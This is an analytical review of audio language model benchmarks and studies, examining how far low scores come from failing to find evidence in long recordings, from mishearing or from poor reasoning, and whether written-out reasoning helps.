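Luck probably explains part of this small difference. The closed models got the first question right 38% of the time on average. If they guessed whenever they hadn't found the change, they found it only about 18% of the time, and over half of their correct first answers were lucky guesses. The "found" group would then include many chains where the model had not found the change.

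The first question is also easier to guess than its four options suggest. Hsu and colleagues wrote a rule that answers it without using the audio. It picks the earlier time if the question is about the first instance, the later time otherwise, and always the smaller count. For the birdsong, this gets the time right and the count wrong. The rule answered the first question correctly in 47.2% of the chains in one half of the benchmark and 43.9% in the other. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the best audio model in *LongAudioSpan*, got 47.8% right.

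Hsu and colleagues also had Qwen3-Omni listen to the minute around the time the rule chose and answer the other two questions from it. The chain score was 35.7% on the first half, higher than any model's in the original study. This doesn't mean the models used such a rule, and most did worse than the rule on the first question. But 10.9% is too low a baseline for judging whether a model found the planted change.

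### Sound against text

To separate hearing from reasoning, the Qwen team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the questions without any audio. It received the question alone, the question with a transcript, or the question with the detailed caption. The scores, in per cent, were:

| | Four options | Open answers | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, question only | 40.9 | – | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4, transcript | 59.7 | 39.9 | 12.6 |
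| GPT-5.4, caption | 80.2 | 56.5 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, audio | 74.6 | 50.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, audio | 72.3 | 49.4 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, audio | 66.3 | 54.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni, audio | 51.5 | 25.4 | 17.6 |

The team argues that a model does better when it can read the facts than when it has to get them from the sound, so the difficulty must lie in getting them. On chain questions, the caption's advantage is 32 points. For these questions, the team added the planted changes to the captions, so GPT-5.4 could look up where they were while the audio models had to find them. The gap is therefore good evidence that finding the changes is hard, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because GPT-5.4 may also reason better than the audio models.

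The caption's lead over the audio is much smaller on the natural questions, at 5.6 points with answer options and 1.9 points without them. For open answers about recordings longer than an hour, Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher from the audio (53.8%) than GPT-5.4 did from the caption (53.0%).

Even those small leads are probably too large, because the team selected questions that suit the caption. They tested each candidate question on a language model and dropped it if the model could usually answer it from the wording alone, could answer it every time with the transcript, or could not answer it even with the full caption. This lowers the wording-only and transcript scores and raises the caption score.

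The effect could be large. In one run of the pipeline, the team discarded about 12% of the candidates at this stage because the model couldn't solve them from the caption, and about 10% passed all three checks. The caption was therefore enough for fewer than half of the questions that survived the first two checks. Many of the discarded questions were probably faulty, and dropping those improves the benchmark. But others may have been answerable from details in the audio that the caption left out, and an audio model might have got some of those right.

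The selection may also favour Qwen models. One Qwen model transcribed the speech, another wrote the questions, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash removed any question whose evidence it couldn't confirm in the audio. This check removed 31% of the candidate perception questions but only 10 to 12% of the others, so the remaining perception questions may be easier to hear than the original set, especially for related models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the descriptions of the sound, which may favour Gemini. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 2.3 points on the four-option questions, too little to rank them confidently even without these concerns.

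The lower scores on longer recordings are also limited evidence of a problem with sound, because GPT-5.4's scores fell too when it worked from text. Between recordings of 10 to 30 minutes and those of over an hour, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus fell by 8.9 points on the four-option questions, while GPT-5.4 fell by 5.9 points with the caption and 11.4 with the transcript. Either long text causes much of the same trouble, or the questions about longer recordings are harder. The answers were no harder to guess, since GPT-5.4's score from the question alone hardly changed with length.

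### Choosing a time and producing one

The closed models scored lowest on perception, averaging 63.8% on four-option questions and 43.6% on open ones. However, they recognised sounds and voices about as well as they answered questions that seem harder. Their low perception scores come from locating and counting, which also require searching through the recording.

Removing the answer options cut locating scores by almost half but lowered counting scores only slightly. Counting scores were already low with the options, so the models seem unable to keep count in either case. One locating question was when the first customer testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording. With the options, all five closed models correctly chose 8:12 over 6:42, 8:24 and 9:10. Without the options, the models answered 1:14, 4:55, 5:28, 8:31 and 8:44.

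Each of those five answers is closer to one of the wrong options than to 8:12, so the models can't have chosen 8:12 by making the same estimate and picking the nearest option. They may be able to check a suggested time against the recording even when they can't produce the right time themselves. Two of the models quoted the testimonial's opening sentence correctly but put it at the wrong time, so they had recognised the words.

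The grading exaggerates the difference somewhat, because an open answer counts as correct only if it is within five seconds of the right time. The answer of 8:31 was 19 seconds off but scored the same as 1:14. Excluding Gemini 3 Flash, whose timing held steady, the closed models' share of correct times in open answers still fell from 42% for the shortest recordings to 23% for the longest. They rarely left the time out, so most failures were wrong times.

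Answer options can also mislead models. On one question that asked for a summary, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four picked a more dramatic wrong answer when given options. The reverse was more common. Counting only open answers that were clearly good or clearly bad, models were right only with options in 19% of all cases and only without them in 6%.

### Giving a model the right passage

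Comparing GPT-5.4 with an audio model changes both the input and the language model. Hsu and colleagues ran a cleaner test with Qwen3-Omni alone. It answered the same four-option questions with no audio, with the full recording, and with only the passages that the benchmark's annotations list as evidence. They used half of LongAudioSpan and nearly all of *VoiceGiraffe*, the test with hour-long recordings. The scores, in per cent, were:

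| Questions | No audio | Full recording | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceGiraffe, all | 34.5 | 51.4 | 74.5 |
| LongAudioSpan, all | 43.5 | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| – recognising | 58.3 | 68.8 | 79.5 |
| – locating | 43.8 | 38.8 | 73.2 |
| – counting | 48.1 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| – causes | 45.6 | 64.9 | 88.9 |
| – logic | 50.8 | 54.1 | 72.9 |
| – links between passages | 25.8 | 45.2 | 71.7 |

The evidence passages include their times, which reveal much of the answer to locating questions. But scores on reasoning questions also rose by 19 to 27 points, so many errors that look like bad reasoning about a long recording must come from failing to find the relevant passage. This supports the Qwen team's conclusion better than the team's own comparison with captions does.

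Counting hardly improved, although this row covers only about 50 questions. If the result holds up, counting is hard for the model even when the audio contains little besides the events to be counted.

Failing to find the evidence explains only some errors. On LongAudioSpan questions whose answer options aren't times, Qwen3-Omni scored 59.9% with the full recording and 73.0% with the evidence alone, so supplying the evidence removed about a third of the errors. The model still got 27% of the questions wrong, and those errors must have other causes, such as mishearing, bad reasoning, incomplete evidence or faulty questions.

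Qwen3-Omni also answered the same LongAudioSpan questions, which are mostly about speech, from its own transcript of the evidence passages. It scored 70.1% from the transcript and 70.9% from the sound, so taking in speech as sound evidently didn't make it harder for the model to reason about. The comparison doesn't rule out mishearing, because misheard words could have hurt both scores equally. On VoiceGiraffe's questions about sounds and voices, the model scored 67.9% from the sound and 48.4% from the transcript, which is expected when the transcript leaves out what the question is about.

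The chain results are similar. Qwen3-Omni's chain score was 17.2% with the full recording. The score rose to 52.2% when Hsu and colleagues gave it only the minute around the right planted change and answered the first question for it, with the correct time and the smaller count. It then got 88.9% of the second questions right but only 56.1% of the third. The model had trouble first with finding the change and then with relating it to the rest of the recording. However, the third score doesn't measure reasoning alone, because the question also covered parts of the recording that the model hadn't heard.

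### Searching in small pieces

Qwen3-Omni can often recognise evidence in a short window that it fails to find in the full recording. In their main method, which required no training, Hsu and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping 20-second windows and asked the model whether each one would help answer the question. They ranked the windows by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then had the model answer from the top three.

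The selected minute overlapped the annotated evidence for 69.2% of the LongAudioSpan questions and 88.5% of the VoiceGiraffe questions. Accuracy with that minute was 53.5% on LongAudioSpan, about the same as with the full recording, and 62.0% on VoiceGiraffe, nearly 11 points higher than with the full recording. On LAT-Bench, the temporal grounding test from Shao and colleagues, the same kind of search gave an average IoU of 0.48. Qwen3-Omni scored 0.12 when it had to give a time span from the whole recording, and LAT-Audio, a model trained for this task, scored 0.46.

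The model could pick out these moments from short windows, so poor hearing can't be the main reason it misses them in a long recording. Part of the difficulty is keeping track of time. Adding written time marks to the full recording raised the average IoU to 0.39, which closed most of the gap with the search.

Some planted changes are hard to detect even in a short window. Hsu and colleagues measured how often a window with a change scored higher than one without, where chance is 50%. This happened 93 to 98% of the time for inserted sounds, silences and noise, 79% for changes in speed, and only 57% for changes in volume. The volume result may be low because a 20-second window can lie entirely inside the louder stretch, leaving the model nothing to compare it with. But it also fits the low loudness scores in STAR-Bench, where models compared pairs of tones.

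The closed models in *LongAudioSpan* had the opposite pattern. They got the first question right most often for altered volume or speed (43.8%) and least often for stretches of silence or noise (32.8%). A silence is obvious in a 20-second window but can be hard to find in an hour-long recording. The higher score for alterations is harder to explain by hearing. Different models may be good at detecting different things, but the scores may also partly reflect guessing, because a simple rule can answer the first question correctly nearly half the time.

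### Short clips with nothing to search for

If models' only difficulty were finding the evidence, they should do well when the entire recording is relevant. In *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions*, Olvera, Stamatiadis and colleagues (2026) tested about 30 models on clips of 5 to 10 seconds, taken mainly from videos recorded with wearable cameras. The models had to identify what a person was doing, such as sweeping a floor, from the sounds of the action.

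People averaged 86.4% when the four options were clearly different and the examples of each activity were typical. The models averaged 32.0%, and the best model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 78.0%. When the options were similar and the examples were atypical, people averaged 58.0% and the best model scored 50.0%. The average model was close to chance on both sets, though many of the models are old or specialise in speech.

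Olvera and colleagues also had models list the sounds they heard before naming the activity. This lowered accuracy for nearly every model, although it should have helped if the models heard the sounds well and only failed to combine them. The lists may have contained errors or left out details that the models could use directly from the audio, such as the rhythm of a broom. Some models may also have struggled with the longer instructions.

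In another test, models first chose a broad category, such as domestic activities, and then a specific activity within it. The best models beat the worst mainly by making fewer mistakes in the first step, not by recovering from them more often. This suggests that early errors matter most, but it doesn't show whether they come from hearing or reasoning, because choosing a category already requires some interpretation of the sounds. Splitting the task this way improved the final answers of 25 of 26 models, so an intermediate step can help when it narrows the possibilities.

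### Gemini's two scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score on VoiceGiraffe's full recordings is even harder to explain next to its result on LongAudioSpan's four-option questions. Here are the scores for the models tested with full recordings on both, in per cent:

| Model | LongAudioSpan | VoiceGiraffe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 68.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni (tests by Hsu and colleagues) | 54.8 | 49.6 |
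| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 40.5 |

The three Qwen models did about equally well on both benchmarks, so VoiceGiraffe's questions don't seem much harder in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher from its own captions, which also suggests that it could hear most of what the questions are about.

Recording length doesn't explain the low score either, although *VoiceGiraffe* attributes it to length. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.8% on LongAudioSpan's longest group, whose recordings average about 90 minutes, much longer than VoiceGiraffe's average recording.

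Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out its reasoning on LongAudioSpan but not on VoiceGiraffe. This difference in settings may account for some of the gap, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.3% on LongAudioSpan without writing out its reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got its high score from captions without doing so either.

The answer format may also have lowered scores on questions about time. VoiceGiraffe gives times in seconds, such as 1,338 to 1,366, while LongAudioSpan uses minutes and seconds. A model that correctly places an event at 22:18 still has to convert that to 1,338 seconds. But questions about time make up only a sixth of the benchmark, so raising Gemini's score on them to the level it reached with captions would add less than eight points to its overall score.

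A fault in how the audio reached Gemini 3.1 Pro would explain more. With the full recordings, it did no better on questions about time, sounds and causes than Qwen3-Omni did with no audio in Hsu and colleagues' tests. It did clearly better only on questions about what people said and how they said it, and on tracking events, so it must have received some usable sound.

Software can shorten a recording without warning. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) describes this with a small Qwen model that can hold only about 22 minutes of audio. By default, the program cuts off the rest and the model answers anyway. Google's limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro is over eight hours, so that limit would not have required a cut, but software that prepares or uploads the files could still have made one. A cut alone would not explain everything, because Gemini should still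 have been able to time events in the part it received.

VoiceGiraffe's annotations give the time of the evidence for nearly every question, so its developers could sort Gemini's answers by that time to check whether the files were cut. If they were, accuracy should drop abruptly to the no-audio level for evidence after a certain minute. If the model instead received the full recordings but handled their length poorly, there is no reason to expect a sharp drop at the same minute in every recording.

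## Whether written-out reasoning helps

If audio language models processed sound well and mainly reasoned badly, writing out intermediate steps should raise their scores, as it often does for text models. So far, models without special training tend to lose accuracy when they reason about a recording, while models trained for it gain a few points.

Fan and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, testing each model on the same MMAU questions with and without reasoning. The three models below all start from Qwen2.5-Omni. Ke-Omni-R had reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers in the right format. CESAR, their own model, also got rewards for the reasoning itself. The scores, in per cent, were:

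| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.6 | 65.2 |
| Ke-Omni-R | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| CESAR | 73.7 | 77.1 |

Writing out its reasoning lowered the original model's accuracy by 3.4 points and raised CESAR's by the same amount. CESAR's training also added 5.1 points when the model answered directly, so most of its improvement didn't depend on written reasoning. The 77.1% is a best case because Fan and colleagues tried reasoning limits of up to 250 tokens and reported the best result. CESAR's accuracy peaked at only 35 to 40 tokens, about two sentences. The original model's accuracy fell sharply as the limit rose.

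The rewards for reasoning are fairly crude. One counts the words that the reasoning shares with the question and the answer, and another counts logical connectives and technical terms. A model could earn both without listening more carefully. But the word-sharing reward addresses a real fault, which is that a model's answer can contradict its reasoning. For example, Ke-Omni-R wrote that a telephone rang three times and then answered "2".

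On MMSU, CESAR raised Qwen2.5-Omni's perception score from 42.5% to 48.5%, but its reasoning score only from 79.8% to 81.1%. People scored 91.2% in perception and 86.8% in reasoning. The model's reasoning score was therefore already close to the human score before the training, and perception had far more room to improve.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on the task. Olvera and colleagues found that versions of models that reason before answering were only about 3 points better at naming an activity directly, but 12 points better when they chose a broad category first. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that reasoning helps only marginally, or even hurts, on perception tasks in multimodal models generally. According to *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), an early study called Audio-CoT found that reasoning could help on easy and medium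 questions but hurt on hard ones.

### Losing track of the sound

Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, suspect that models lose track of the recording as they write. To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro caption each MMAR clip and then sort every sound mentioned in a model's written reasoning, or trace, into one of four categories: matched (real, necessary and used well), invented, real but misused, or real but irrelevant and harmless. Gemini also listed the necessary sounds that the trace left out.

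Suppose a model has to say whether the alarm in the kitchen recording explains the footsteps, and the necessary sounds are the alarm, the footsteps and the window. In its reasoning trace, the model uses the alarm and the footsteps correctly, mentions the tap in passing, invents a barking dog, and takes the closing door as a sign that someone left. Two of the five sounds in the trace are matched, so the trace's perception accuracy is 40%. It also omits the window, one of the three necessary sounds.

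Perception accuracy was 31.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 54.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.2% for Step-Audio-R1.1. In four open models, both perception accuracy and the share of correct answers fell as the written-out reasoning got longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Audio showed no such decline.

Harder questions might simply have longer traces, so Mao and colleagues also compared traces within the same level of difficulty. For all six models compared, perception accuracy was lower in long traces than in short ones on both easy and medium questions. On medium questions, it fell from 37.3% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 60.7% to 48.3% for Step-Audio-R1. But a model may write more because it hasn't recognised the sounds. Fan and colleagues changed the length limit and kept the questions the same, which is better evidence that length itself can hurt performance.

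The measure builds in some link between perception accuracy and right answers, because a sound counts as matched only if the model used it well, and the judge knows the right answer. The prompt also asked the commercial models and those without training in reasoning to answer first and explain afterwards, so a mistake in the explanation can't have caused a wrong answer. The researchers found that the open models still declined when the order was reversed, but report no such check for the commercial ones. People agreed with about 92% of Gemini's judgements on 100 examples.

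### Training a model to describe before it reasons

Mao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni to write reasoning traces that describe the relevant sounds in order, answer a series of smaller questions, and review the result. They first trained it on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 41,500 questions. A text model scored the description against a caption and scored each step. They combined the step scores using a geometric mean, which penalises a single bad step much more than an ordinary average would. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63.

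The researchers compared this method, MPAR², with two simpler kinds of reinforcement learning. All scores are in per cent:

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | Perception accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 55.2 | 31.7 | 9 |
| To answer directly | 70.6 | 57.2 | 32.5 | 6 |
| To reason, rewarding answer and format | 68.3 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 549 |
| MPAR² | 74.6 | 60.3 | 63.5 | 497 |

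Ordinary training in reasoning did worse than training to answer directly, although the reasoning model wrote 87 times as much. MPAR² beat direct answering by 3 to 4 points. Its perception accuracy nearly doubled, but the test measures agreement with a Gemini caption, and the training had rewarded much the same thing. Direct answering remains competitive. Omni-R1, which Rouditchenko and colleagues trained without written reasoning, scored 62.1% on MMAR in the same comparison, slightly more than MPAR².

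The elaborate rewards account for only a small part of the gain on MMAU. The model already scored 72.8% when it was rewarded only for the correct answer and the three-part format.

### Reasoning from an imagined transcript

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at StepFun have another explanation for why reasoning fails. In *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report*, they argue that models reason about text when they should reason about sound. Asked about a sad song, a model may point to sad lyrics and ignore the minor key and falling melody. The researchers call this "textual surrogate reasoning" and blame training examples that came from text models. They base the diagnosis on case studies and don't say how often the problem occurs.

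Their training starts with reasoning about text, mainly mathematics and code, alongside audio questions that mostly have no written reasoning. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. The researchers select questions that depend on qualities such as timbre, pitch and rhythm.
2. The current model writes several reasoned answers to each.
3. A filter keeps the answers that are right, follow logically and mention features of the sound.
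4. The model trains on these answers and on text reasoning.
5. Reinforcement learning gives 0.8 points for a right answer and 0.2 for including any reasoning.

The filter selects traces that talk about sound, but a model can write such a trace without using the sound. In one published trace, Step-Audio-R1 writes "Listening to the clip again" and describes tapping its foot to a 28-second song. The model can attend to the same audio tokens again, but it doesn't receive the song a second time. LAT-Audio, the model from Shao and colleagues, does receive a passage of the recording again while it reasons.

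The table compares Step-Audio-R1 with its predecessor, in per cent:

| Test | Step-Audio 2 | Step-Audio-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio (spoken logic problems) | 59.1 | 98.7 |
| Spoken MQA (spoken mathematics) | 88.8 | 95.2 |
| MMSU (speech) | 64.3 | 75.9 |
| Wild Speech (conversation) | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| MMAU (sound, music and speech) | 78.0 | 77.7 |

All the gains are on tests of speech, and the largest is on logic problems that a model could solve from a transcript. The model did not improve on MMAU, the only test here that includes music and everyday sound. These results are good evidence that the model can reason about what people say, but they hardly show that it reasons better about sound in general.

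The report has no scores for Step-Audio-R1 with its reasoning switched off. The closest comparison is a version trained without the 0.2-point reward for including reasoning. Its traces shrank from about 3,000 tokens to fewer than 1,500, and it scored 76.5% on MMAU, compared with 77.7% with the reward. The difference is 12 questions in 1,000, which could be due to chance.

### Grading the steps

*The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that graded reasoning traces as well as answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote five criteria for each MMAR question, based on a human-annotated solution. GPT-4o then decided which criteria a trace met. A trace's score was the share of criteria it met, or zero if the final answer was wrong.

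One question asks for the depth of a well from the sound of a stone thrown into it. The splash comes eight seconds after the throw, which includes the stone's fall and the sound's return:

½gt₁² = 340t₂, with t₁ + t₂ = 8

The correct distance is about 257 metres. A model estimated the delay at 2 to 2.5 seconds and multiplied half of that by the speed of sound, as if timing an echo. This gives 340 to 425 metres, but the model still chose the correct range, 200 to 300 metres. Its reasoning trace scored 0.4, but grading only the answer would have given it full marks.

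The grading is fairly coarse. People picked the better of two traces in 50 cases, and the trace they picked scored higher than the other in 17, lower in 2 and the same in 31.

Teams could enter a single model or an agent, a system that combines several models and tools. Tu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, describe the agent with the most right answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Cogito*, describe what appears to be the third-placed single model, since its scores and method match. The last column divides the trace score by accuracy, which gives the average score on correctly answered questions:

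| System | Trace score | Accuracy | Trace score when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning agent | 69.8 | 76.9 | 0.91 |
| VISA | 66.2 | 77.4 | 0.86 |
| Winning single model | 65.3 | 74.0 | 0.88 |
| Audio-Cogito | 62.2 | 71.7 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 58.0 | 68.0 | 0.85 |

Agents lead single models by more on trace scores than on accuracy, and Ma and colleagues conclude from this that agents reason more soundly. But a trace scores zero if its answer is wrong, and more than half of the winning agent's trace-score lead over the winning single model comes from getting more answers right.

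The agents also had better evidence to reason from. The winner had more than 40 audio tools and could query the recording again when an answer was uncertain. VISA used a vision model to count events and measure their duration from spectrograms. Such methods can be slow. Another entry, described in *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering* (2026), takes 8 to 10 minutes per question. The second-placed single model, a version of Qwen3-Omni-Thinking modified to increase its attention to the audio, scored 71.0% without extra training.

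Audio-Cogito trained Qwen3-Omni-Thinking on 545,000 examples of its own reasoning. A sister model wrote the questions, imitating examples from a pool of about 500. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking then reasoned through them without access to the official answers, and a filter removed reasoning that reached a different answer or seemed to describe sounds that weren't in the recording. Training on the remaining examples raised the model's accuracy from 68.0% to 71.7%. When the sister model had no example questions to imitate, the trained model scored only 68.9%, so most of the gain depended on the kinds of question in the training data.

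The same paper reports 66.9% for Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, the version that answers directly. If the two versions are otherwise comparable, reasoning added about 11 correct answers per 1,000 questions. The reasoning version scored 7 points higher on speech but 4 points lower on music. Comparing scores across papers is even less reliable. Step-Audio-R1 scores 58.6% on MMAR in *Audio-Cogito* and 67.4% in *When Scaling Fails*, a larger difference than most of the gains from reasoning.

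### Six measures of a trace

ARIA-Rubrics needs neither human solutions nor a large model as judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had nine models write under four headings (perception, analysis, reasoning and answer) and averaged six measures:

| What it measures | How |
|---|---|
| Grounding | CLAP compares each named sound with the recording |
| Coherence | Similarity in meaning between successive steps |
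| Substance | A small language model rates how informative each step is |
| Progress | Whether each step makes the right answer easier to predict |
| Entailment | Whether each step follows from the one before |
| Vocabulary | How close the words are to 417 terms for sounds |

Only the first measure uses the recording, and it can miss a decisive error. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that a speaker with an Indian accent had no regional accent, but its trace still scored highly.

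The researchers describe three modes of written-out reasoning. In "Reasoning", the written text, or trace, leads to the answer. In "Scaffolding", the trace has the right structure but makes little sense, and in "Decoration" it has no effect on the answer. To assign models to these modes, the researchers replaced traces with random words or with well-structured but false reasoning. They classed GPT-4o Audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni as "Reasoning" because these models resisted the false reasoning and went back to the sound. They classed Qwen2-Audio and R1-AQA, a model trained from it, as "Decoration" because their answers ignored the trace. But a model's answer stays the same whether it resists false reasoning or ignores the trace, so this test alone can't separate "Reasoning" from "Decoration".

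The required headings may also have lowered some models' scores. R1-AQA scored 26.3% on MMAU when it had to use the headings, which is about chance, but 65.6% in the tests by Mao and colleagues. A low ARIA score could therefore partly reflect trouble with an unfamiliar format.

ARIA's correlation with human ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.56 for grounding, the best single measure. Most of the published significance levels fit a comparison of 18 averages, one for each model on each of two benchmarks. If the correlation was calculated from those averages, it suggests that ARIA and people broadly agree about which models write better traces, but it doesn't establish that ARIA can pick out an individual bad trace. The paper also gives two different sizes for the human study, 45 raters and 450 traces in one place and 9 raters and 90 traces in another.

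### Whether the trace produced the answer

A model's written reasoning may make sense without showing how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that text models often use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and can keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, separately changed the written-out reasoning (the trace) and the sound in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Answers often changed when they cut a trace short, added mistakes or replaced it with filler, so the traces influenced the answers. The sound had less influence on the traces. When silence replaced the MMAU recordings, Audio Flamingo 3's new traces still scored 3.65 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. Some similarity is inevitable when the question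 stays the same, but Qwen2.5-Omni often responded that it heard nothing.

Together, these results suggest that reasoning can backfire when the answer depends on the reasoning trace but the trace barely depends on the audio, because an early mistake can carry through to the end. Training models to cite evidence may help. In *Listen First, Then Answer*, Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cite times in the recording as it reasoned. The model attended more to the audio and improved on four speech tests.

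In *SEABED*, Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026) audited the reasons that three models gave for their answers about Southeast Asian speech. Another AI model compared these reasons with transcripts and other reference data. Of the right answers, 75.7% had reasons that fitted the evidence, while 15.1% had unsupported or contradictory ones. That share ranged from 8.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 26.1% for MERaLiON, a regional model. Rajgarhia and colleagues note that the audit can't show whether the audio caused an answer.

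*SEABED* is also one of the few sources here with long recordings, which are conversations of 7 to 23 minutes. Faulty reasoning caused 16.4% of the errors on these recordings, compared with 3.8% overall. But the audit covered only about 36 long-recording questions per model, so the 16.4% probably comes from around ten answers.

### The same experiment with an hour of sound

Most of the other results come from the short clips of MMAU and MMAR. Gemini 3.1 Pro used reasoning on LongAudioSpan but not on VoiceGiraffe. The questions also differ between the two, so comparing its scores can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

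Results from short clips may not carry over to long recordings. Step-Audio-R1 receives 12.5 tokens per second of audio, so a 28-second song takes up 350 tokens, while a typical reasoning trace in its later training had about 2,500, or seven times as many. An hour of audio would take up 45,000 tokens, and the same trace would add less than 6%. The trace would draw less attention away from the audio, but the model would have much more audio to search.

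A proper test would give one model the same questions with and without written reasoning, and would ensure that it didn't reason in writing before its direct answers. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent written reasoning in the "direct" condition. In their own tests, the most accurate model gained 2.7 points from reasoning compared with answers it gave when asked not to reason, and 16.0 points compared with answers it was forced to give immediately. These were text models, but the same control would work for audio.

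The recordings would need written time markers like those of Kutsakov and colleagues, so that a model that reasons well doesn't fail just because it has lost track of time in the recording.

Each question should then be tested with three separate inputs: the full hour, only the relevant passages, and a correct written timeline. If the model mainly struggles to reason, writing out steps should help even when it has the timeline. If it mainly struggles to find the evidence, writing out steps should help mainly with the full hour, and probably more if the model can listen to passages again. Re-listening would need its own condition, because it gives the model new evidence as well as more time to reason. If the model mishears the sounds, the timeline should help more than any amount of reasoning.

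If researchers planted events in the recordings, they could check traces against known times instead of another model's captions. For example, moving the footsteps ahead of the alarm should change both the trace and the answer.

The test would also have to be large. If reasoning changes whether an answer is right on a fifth of the questions, a test with 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, barely small enough to detect the 3.4-point gain that Fan and colleagues found. With 2,000 questions the margin is about 2 points, though it would be wider if many questions shared the same recording.
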